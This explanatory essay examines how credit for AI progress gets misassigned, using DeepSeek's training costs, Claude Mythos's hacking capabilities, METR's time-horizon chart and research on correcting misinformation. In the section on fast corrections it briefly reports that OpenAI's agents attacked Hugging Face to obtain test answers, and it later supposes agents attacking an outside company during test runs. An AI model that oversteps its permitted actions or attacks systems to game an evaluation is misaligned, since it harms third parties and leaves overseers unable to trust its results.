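ChatGPT was better in some ways than the model it was built on. OpenAI had trained it further using people's rankings of its answers, and anyone could use it through a web page without writing a program. These changes let the public notice abilities that had mostly existed for months, so ChatGPT was a bigger step in ease of use than in intelligence. Someone who dated the whole advance to November 2022 would have overestimated the pace of AI progress and credited OpenAI with what MIT Technology Review calls decades of research.

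*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines chatbot companies' websites, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis argues that powerful promoters and excited journalists built up the hype together. One of the hype's four ingredients was "the battle", in which the press and the companies presented AI as a contest between technology giants. Readers who follow AI as a contest will naturally credit progress to whichever company is winning.

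His account fits the months after the launch better than the launch itself. Some of OpenAI's staff expected the launch to bore people, which suggests that the staff had not planned a sensation.

### Why shares of credit don't add up

Even with complete information, there may be no single answer to how much each cause contributed to an improvement. Suppose a company makes its AI training 12 times as efficient through better software (3 times), better data (2 times) and better chips (2 times). Without the better software, training would be only 4 times as efficient, a loss of 67%. Losing only the better data or only the better chips would reduce efficiency by 50%. Each of the three teams can therefore truthfully claim at least half the credit, and their shares add up to 167%.

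Adding the causes one at a time doesn't show how much each contributed, because a cause's gain depends on the order. If the software comes first, it raises efficiency from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. If it comes last, it raises efficiency from 4 to 12, a gain of 8.

Some methods divide credit into shares that add up to 100%. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a cause's average contribution across every possible order of adding the causes. Another method divides the logarithm of the gain, so every doubling gets the same credit regardless of when it happened.

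| Method | Software (3 times) | Data (2 times) | Chips (2 times) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed | 67% | 50% | 50% | 167% |
| Shapley value | 42% | 29% | 29% | 100% |
| Logarithms | 44% | 28% | 28% | 100% |

The top row is the one to use for predicting what would happen without the software, though the lower two are tidier. Someone who read that software deserved 42% of the credit might wrongly conclude that the company would keep 58% of its efficiency without it.

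Even research estimates of how much AI progress is due to better algorithms depend on which systems are compared, so such an estimate means little unless those systems are named. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses Shapley values to divide the credit for better image recognition between algorithms, computing power and data. It credits algorithms with 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, a famous 2012 system, to the later ResNeXt-101, but with only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which came later still.

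*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months (95% interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). Growth in computing power contributed even more to performance gains.

Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they normally estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for computing power. That estimate also includes the effects of anything else nobody measured.

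Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which improvements accounted for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual improvements on small models. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the same improvements measured in combination gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Two improvements that partly fix the same problem add less together than their separate gains suggest.

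The researchers also found that the biggest improvement, the *Transformer* design behind today's language models, helped more at larger scales. It was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at a modest standard of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They estimated by extrapolation that it was about 77 times as efficient in the largest training runs of 2017. Because more computing power increases the Transformer's advantage, dividing the credit between the two is partly arbitrary.

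Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, less than the full 22,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain came from the Transformer and a later change in how developers balanced a model's size against the amount of training text. These figures rely on a long extrapolation, since the largest model the team trained had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion.

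*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them. Suppose a company's algorithms are rated 10, its computing power is rated 4, and its AI's ability equals the lower of the two. Doubling the computing power to 8 doubles the AI's ability, while doubling the algorithms to 20 changes nothing. An observer would give the added computing power all the credit, although it would have made no difference if the algorithms had also been rated only 4.

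METR estimates that using AI in research produced about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But if the causes multiplied each other's effects, removing the other causes could have reduced the acceleration by much more than 20%.

### DeepSeek

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it said was comparable to leading American ones. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors panicked, and Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value in a day. A popular explanation was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

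The figure came from DeepSeek (2024), which reported using 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) to train V3. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek clearly stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also left out the further training that produced R1, the model that caused the panic.

People were therefore comparing one training run with the budgets of whole companies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips, which he valued at about $1 billion.

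Amodei argued that even the real saving was in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the American ones from the year before should now cost about a quarter as much. He thought V3 was worse than those models, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so it would be "on trend" if it cost about 8 times less than they did.

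There is independent support for the fourfold guess. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the drop in cost down to two trends. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, and better hardware doubles performance for the same money every two years. Over one year this gives

$$2^{12/8}\times2^{12/24}=2^{1.5}\times2^{0.5}=4$$

RAND also cites the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. On average, the cost fell by a factor of a little under four each year.

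The trend is uncertain, however. With the interval of 5 to 14 months that Ho and colleagues gave for algorithms, costs would fall 2.6-fold to 7.5-fold each year, and the "on trend" saving would be 5 to 15 times. That range refutes the idea that DeepSeek had made AI hundreds of times cheaper overnight, but it is too wide to show whether DeepSeek's engineers were better than average.

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China, which some people thought DeepSeek had made pointless. RAND's article argues for the same limits. Amodei and RAND are both open about this. It doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the numbers they had to guess.

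The most important guess is the factor of two for quality. A reply published on Hugging Face's website, *Anthropic CEO* (2025), accepted much of the essay but claimed that Amodei had mixed up two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taking the model's age from the original and its superior coding from a newer one. If V3 was as good as the original, the factor of two should disappear.

The table shows how much depends on this, assuming "a few $10M's" means $30 million. The last row uses a different model for comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, on better chips, and performed no better than V3.

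| Comparison | V3's saving | Saving expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Amodei's factor of two | 5 times | 6 to 8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without it | 5 times | 3 to 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, in chip-hours | 11 times | Under 2 times |

So DeepSeek was slightly behind the trend, slightly ahead of it or far ahead of it, depending on the comparison. The comparison with Llama probably makes DeepSeek look further ahead than it was, because Meta's design was expensive. Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 used a technique called *mixture of experts* and needed only 37 billion of its 671 billion. DeepSeek didn't invent the technique, but Amodei agrees that its engineers took it further than anyone had before.

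Another check suggests that DeepSeek's figure was at least plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The formulas predict only how much computing time it should take to train such a model, not how good the model should be.

The Hugging Face reply also argued that there were two curves, one for American models and one for open Chinese models, which had caught up. Amodei partly concedes this, calling it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost. DeepSeek deserves little credit for AI getting cheaper, but much more for a Chinese company joining the leaders.

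Corrections have contained mistakes too. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an automated fact-checker that correctly flagged a sentence about DeepSeek-V3's training for giving a thousand times too many chip-hours. But the checker also wrongly described the $5.6 million cost as an outside estimate that didn't appear in DeepSeek's paper, although the paper's introduction gives that total. A human reviewer had marked the sentence as right, but a final judge sided with the checker because of the error in chip-hours and didn't mention the checker's mistake about the cost.

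### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar model. The organizations soon reported a large number of serious flaws.

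The flood could mean that Mythos was a leap, as Anthropic said. But all AI models were getting better at hacking, Anthropic may have trained this one specially for it, and companies were suddenly spending much more to find flaws. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. An attacker needs to do both, but a model can improve at one more than the other.

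Epoch combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

About 15 months passed between early 2025 and April 2026. Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend, so it represented about 22 months of progress at the trend's pace. By this rough estimate, the general trend accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement and Mythos's own leap for one-third, although Epoch's interval puts the leap's share anywhere from a sixth to nearly half. Both parts are large, so it is wrong to describe Mythos as pure hype or as wholly unexpected.

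If the trend had continued without Mythos, another model would have reached its level around November 2026. Mythos's lead was shorter on some tasks. *5 Takes on Mythos* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company. By July, the Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could also take over a simulated company network.

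*5 Takes on Mythos* describes the public reaction as a threshold effect. AI had found previously unknown flaws as early as 2024, but Mythos was the first model to make people notice. Until then, they could dismiss the danger as a matter of test scores. The article criticizes newspapers for mostly treating Mythos as a computer security story and not connecting it with general AI progress. It also responds well to critics who say earlier models could already do the same things, pointing out that progress must be very fast if an ability counts as old because another model had it four months ago.

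#### Was Mythos trained to hack?

Some AI researchers suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos to hack. Hacking would suit this method, because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. The results also fit, since Mythos improved most at hacking, a good deal at programming, and less at most other things.

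Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos to hack, and that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. The test results can't show whether this is true, because a general improvement could also produce a sudden gain in hacking if it took the model past a threshold. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's training records to check.

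How long Anthropic's lead was likely to last depended partly on whether it came from special training or general ability. Rivals could have copied special training quickly with models they already had, but they would have needed better models to match a lead in general ability.

#### Better models or more spending?

Epoch also counted publicly recorded flaws rated High or Critical at 21 organizations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. At the same time, Project Glasswing was offering participants up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, though they may have used much less. OpenAI had a similar programme.

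The number of flaws found is the amount of searching multiplied by the number found per unit of searching. May's figure was 3.62 times the baseline, which is compatible with very different stories:

| Growth in searching since 2025 | Flaws found per unit of searching, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times as many |
| 2 times | 1.8 times as many |
| 3.6 times | The same |
| 5 times | 0.7 times as many |

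Nobody outside these organizations knows which row is closest to the truth. A fair test would give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget. The companies' own reports are not a substitute. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said advanced AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was using OpenAI's models as well as Mythos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as elite human researchers but noted that it hadn't found any new kinds of flaw.

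Sceptics often cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

But several AI tools had already searched curl, and its maintainers had fixed what they found. Whichever tool goes last has the fewest bugs left to find, so the order matters, as it does when dividing credit between software and chips. The result is good evidence that the earlier tools were very capable, but weaker evidence about how Mythos compares with them, because nobody knows what Mythos would have found if it had gone first.

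Epoch concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget is uncertain. Epoch thinks the advantage lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

#### Corrections that went too far

Some people argued that Mythos couldn't be a leap because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released publicly without causing a disaster. One problem Epoch found with this comparison was that Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had used an early one, which was indeed very close to GPT-5.5. Their comparisons were accurate, but people were arguing about the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants in April.

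The other problem was that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests, which can hide a difference between models. The invented models D and E, with horizons of 16 and 32 hours, would look almost the same on half-hour tasks, succeeding 97% and 98.5% of the time. On eight-hour tasks, they would succeed 67% and 80% of the time. Newer, harder tests later showed a large difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 in exploitation.

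AISLE, a startup that sells software for finding security flaws, tested whether eight smaller or cheaper models could recognize two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. All eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Many commentators took these results as proof that Mythos was nothing new.

However, AISLE had given the models the relevant pieces of code, along with hints about what to look for. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program and asked it to find a problem. Recognizing a flaw in an isolated piece of code is much easier, mainly because there are few chances for a false alarm. Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces and one of them has a flaw. A model that always recognizes the flaw, but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pieces, will seem perfect to someone who shows it only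 the flawed piece, but on the whole program it will report about 51 problems, of which about 50 are false alarms.

The security company Semgrep used a method closer to Anthropic's. It pointed several models, including Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, to the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw.

AISLE believes other software can narrow the search before a cheap model analyzes the code. It later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way, which supports its case for simple flaws. But it didn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw, which Anthropic had described as the subtler of the two, and it never tested whether the cheap models could build a working attack.

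## How a mistaken explanation is corrected

A retracted claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after they have accepted the retraction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. For example, someone can accept that DeepSeek alone didn't make AI cheap and still reason a month later as if it had.

### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment uses an invented news story about a warehouse fire. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people the story as a series of short messages. An early message suggested that somebody had carelessly stored flammable liquids in a closet, and a later one retracted this, saying the closet had been empty. The researchers then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

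Many people still mentioned the liquids after the correction. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even when people clearly remember it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual pattern, in which people who read a correction rely on the false cause less than people who don't, but often more than people who never heard the false cause.

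Johnson and Seifert found that readers made just as many false inferences when the correction came immediately as when it came later in the story. This counts against the theory that readers had already drawn conclusions from the liquids and couldn't find and undo them all. If that were the reason, an immediate correction should have worked better, because readers would have had less time to draw conclusions.

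A better explanation is that denying a cause without offering another leaves the event unexplained. Learning that the closet was empty doesn't tell people why the warehouse exploded, so when asked about the explosions, they return to the only cause they have. When Johnson and Seifert supplied evidence of arson as another cause, people relied on the liquids much less.

Saying "DeepSeek didn't make AI cheap" leaves a similar gap, because AI did become cheaper and the reader still doesn't know why. It helps to add that better algorithms and chips had been cutting the cost for years. Sometimes the reader also needs to know why a change looked sudden. For example, a model may have become just reliable enough to be worth using.

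### How well corrections work

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect, called the continued influence effect, was small on average (a correlation of 0.05 in size, p = 0.045), so corrections usually remove most of the effect of misinformation.

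Walter and Murphy (2018) measured the effects of corrections in *How to unring the bell*. The last column of this table converts their correlations into the approximate chance that a random person who saw a correction believes the false claim less than a random person who didn't. The conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size and that belief in each follows a bell curve. If a correction had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

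| Kind of misinformation | Correlation | Chance of believing it less |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.35 | 70% |
| Invented for an experiment | 0.48 | 78% |
| From the real world | 0.14 | 58% |
| Health | 0.27 | 65% |
| Marketing | 0.18 | 60% |
| Politics | 0.15 | 58% |

The warehouse fire is fictional, so it probably makes correction look easier than it is. False claims about AI launches concern real events and are often marketing, which suggests that a single correction will help only modestly.

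Results were much less encouraging in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), which covered 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science did not work on average. The estimated effect was 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

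Researchers can compare people who read a correction with two different groups. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how likely it is that flammable liquids caused a fire. Those who never heard of the liquids average 2, those who read the correction average 4, and those who read only the false claim average 8. The correction lowered the average rating by four points but left it two points higher than if people had never heard of the liquids. Both differences are useful, but averaging them, with +4 for the reduction and −2 for what remains, gives +1, which describes neither.

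The research blog Data Colada argues that the 2023 paper made this mistake. It compares the result to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five he still hoped to lose and concluding that the diet did nothing. Chan and Albarracin (2025), who wrote the 2023 paper, confirm in their reply that they combined studies of correction with studies of continued influence. The critics seem to be right, and the null result is a poor reason to give up on corrections.

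A correction is far more likely to have too little effect than to strengthen the false belief, which some people have feared and which is called a *backfire effect*. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported one in 2010 among conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction, but the effect has not held up as a general rule. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. A few individuals may still hold a false belief more firmly after a correction.

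### What makes a correction work better

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's worldview and come from whoever made the false claim. They work less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim many times, or when the correction came late. Walter and Murphy found that appeals to coherence worked better than fact-checking or appeals to credibility. This result fits the warehouse experiment, since a second cause makes the story coherent again.

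OpenAI's Kevin Weil was the best person to correct his own claim about the Erdős problems, but people can also trust an outsider's correction. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found in an experiment that people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest.

Johnson and Seifert's finding about immediate corrections doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit of correcting a claim quickly, because they varied the delay within one short story, while a false claim about AI can circulate for months. National Geographic took nearly six months to edit its polar bear video, and by then most viewers were no longer paying attention.

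Correcting an explanation quickly can also make it harder to get the cause right. OpenAI quickly explained that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, but METR's better account of their motives took another five weeks. If nobody yet knows the cause, the honest correction is to say so and list the likely causes, since a confident guess may itself need correcting later.

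The order of the sentences in a correction matters less than many guides to debunking suggest. One popular format, the "truth sandwich", puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* tested it on 1,046 people and found it no better than stating the false claim first and the facts after it. Both formats worked very well. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

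Repetition is more promising, because corrections fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders about accuracy made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. Warning people beforehand also helps if the warning is specific. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who had first been given a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect relied less on a retracted claim, but still relied on it somewhat.

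### How climate scientists attribute extreme weather

Climate scientists face a similar problem when journalists ask whether climate change caused a heatwave. Heatwaves happened long before people burned coal, so a plain "yes" overstates the link. But saying that nobody can blame climate change for a single event understates it, by suggesting that warming made no difference.

Their solution is to compare probabilities. They define the event, such as three days above a certain temperature in a certain region. Using weather records and climate models, they estimate its yearly probability in today's climate (*p*₁) and in a climate without human-caused warming (*p*₀). The result is the *probability ratio*:

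$$\text{PR}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If a heatwave has a 5% chance each year now and would have had a 1% chance without warming, warming made it five times as likely. Over 1,000 years, there would be about 50 such heatwaves instead of 10. Warming accounts for 40 of the 50, but nobody can tell which ones. In 2004, Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen used this approach to estimate that human influence had very probably at least doubled the chance of a European summer as hot as 2003's.

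A cause can explain little of an event's size and still greatly change its probability. Suppose the temperature of the year's hottest day has a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and warming raises its average by 1°C. The chance that it is at least 3.5°C above the old average then rises from about 1% to about 5%. If it is 3.5°C above, warming contributed only 1°C of that, but made a day at least that hot about five times as likely. Someone who says the heat was mostly natural and someone who says it was mostly due to warming could both be right, if the first means how hot the day was and the second means how likely such a day was.

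### What it would take to do this for AI

Anyone estimating how many times more likely Claude Mythos made an AI hacking success would first have to define the event without naming Mythos. If the event were "Mythos completes the simulated attack", its probability would be zero without Mythos, so the ratio would be infinite and useless. A better definition is "Some AI model completes the simulated attack by the end of April 2026".

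The size of Mythos's effect also depends on the deadline. Suppose the chance of success by April was 90% with Mythos and 30% without it, while the chance by November was 99% with Mythos and 90% without it. Mythos then made success three times as likely by April but only 1.1 times as likely by November. In this example, Mythos mainly made success come sooner, since it would probably have happened by November anyway.

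The hardest part is estimating the probability without Mythos. Climate scientists can run a climate model thousands of times with and without human emissions. Nobody has a comparable model of the AI industry, and Mythos's rivals might also have acted differently without it.

Incidents in tests are easier to explain because companies can repeat the tests. OpenAI could in principle run its hacking test 20 times with a new model and 20 times with an old one, keeping the tasks, safeguards and number of agents the same. If agents attacked an outside company in eight runs with the new model and two with the old one, the new model would have made an attack four times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval would run from almost no difference to more than 16 times as likely. OpenAI would have to count runs rather than agents, because agents that share messages influence each other. Each run would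 also need a sealed imitation of the internet.

The closest existing attempt is METR's study of why Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

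One can put METR's estimate in the same form as the statements about the weather. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI use caused 80% of that increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI use, so AI use made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Infobae reports that the overall speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Even if the 80% were exactly right, that range would put the speed-up from AI use between about 1.2 and 2.1 times. The calculation also assumes that the effects of the different causes add rather than multiply.

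METR had the same difficulty with its comparison. It warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates little weight because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

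### METR's chart as a correction

METR's chart of time horizons works well to correct the belief that one model started AI's rapid progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers who see these figures in order can tell that the rise began before Opus 4.6.

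But people misread the chart too. A February 2026 article in MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR's *February 2026 progress report* recommended the article as "particularly nuanced".

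Two weeks earlier, METR (2026) had published a note by one of the main researchers behind the chart, who went through its limits in detail. The most common misreadings are these:

| What people think the chart shows | What METR measured |
|---|---|
| AI becomes twice as good every few months. | The length of task doubles. The need for human help may not halve, because failures on longer tasks are harder to fix. |
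| AI can do 12-hour tasks of any kind. | The tasks are mostly in software and research. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. |
| People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. | Half the attempts at the horizon fail. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. |
| A model with a slightly higher score is better. | The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. |
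| The chart predicts when AI will replace workers. | All the tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that last months involve working with other people. |

The METR researcher put the "coffee-making time horizon" of Claude 4.5 Sonnet at only about two minutes. The Star reports that optimists and people who fear a catastrophe both cite the chart, though it doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover.

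Gary Marcus thinks METR is partly to blame. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care METR took with its tasks and technical report, but says its blog and tweets dropped the report's qualifications. He also rejects measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Fithian's findings support this objection for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where he found almost no link between time and difficulty, but the link was fairly steady for tasks of other lengths.

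The METR researcher argues that the slope matters more than any model's exact horizon, and arithmetic supports this. GPT-2, from February 2019, may have had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour six years later. The horizon doubled every 5.6 months if it started at half a second, or every 7 months if it started at three seconds. A sixfold error in the first horizon therefore changes the doubling time by only about a quarter.

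A single new point on the chart shouldn't cause much excitement. Lee thinks METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 did a lot to convince people that progress was speeding up, although the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In April he couldn't tell whether the acceleration was real. METR's later study of Anthropic is much better evidence that it was real, because it used many models over time.

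A noisy measurement can still be a good reason to revise a forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the figure literally but already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

The chart also doesn't show what caused the progress. It can show that progress began before a particular model, but a correction needs other evidence to offer a cause in place of the mistaken one.

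### A sample correction

Suppose somebody claims that Claude Mythos is the reason AI has become so capable. One could reply:

AI was improving quickly before Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026. In METR's tests, the longest programming tasks that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about four minutes in March 2023 to three hours in August 2025. Several companies drove this growth with more computing power and better training methods. Mythos continued the trend and was well ahead of it in hacking. Without Mythos, AI would probably have reached the same level some months later.

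The opening gives a fact that doesn't fit the claim, which is more useful than just saying "Mythos didn't cause this". METR's figures then provide two comparable measurements from before Mythos, so readers can see the trend for themselves. The sentence about computing power and training supplies an alternative cause, as the arson did in the warehouse story.

Giving Mythos some credit makes the correction more accurate, and more believable to people who noticed a real change when Mythos came out. The correction ends with what to expect, which matters to anyone deciding whether to regulate or rely on one company.

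The ending is also the least certain part. It applies to the level AI had reached in April 2026. If Mythos helped Anthropic build its next models faster, as METR's study suggests is possible, its absence could have delayed later progress by more than a few months. A longer correction should include this caveat, but most readers of a short one need only the main point.

### Correctors with an interest in the outcome

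People who correct claims about AI often stand to benefit from the correction, as Amodei did with DeepSeek. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was criticizing a rival when he called Weil's post embarrassing, but the post was wrong.

METR is more independent, but not completely. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, while AI companies give it computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. METR's attention to the weaknesses of its own chart is reassuring, since the chart made it famous.

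It can be hard to tell which findings would benefit a company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to study the company. A finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed could attract investors, but it could also alarm regulators. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running its models. The first figure makes OpenAI look advanced, and the second makes it look less dangerous. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's motives whether either figure is wrong, so they need outsiders to check the data.

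### When people conclude that nothing has changed

A correction can be accurate and still leave people believing that AI isn't improving. MIT Technology Review published a set of articles called "Hype Correction" in response to exaggerated claims about AI. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, the answer in one article to whether AI would replace lawyers was "not yet, and maybe not ever". That was a sensible reply to people who thought AI could replace lawyers because it had passed the bar exam. But somebody who remembered only that AI had been overhyped might have been surprised by how much it improved in 2026.

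In METR's November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Newsroom America reports that METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Someone who knows only the first finding will think AI has made no progress at this work. A fair summary needs both findings, because the first shows how capable the models are now and the second gives some idea of how fast they are improving.

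Corrections also go out of date. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to people who took METR's first study as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. At the time, METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Starting from one hour in February 2025, that pace would lead to 167-hour tasks, or a month of work, in mid-2029. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, AI would reach that length in August 2027. Neither date is a forecast of when AI could replace workers, but if the faster pace continues, anyone still relying on the older trend would expect month-long tasks almost two years too late.
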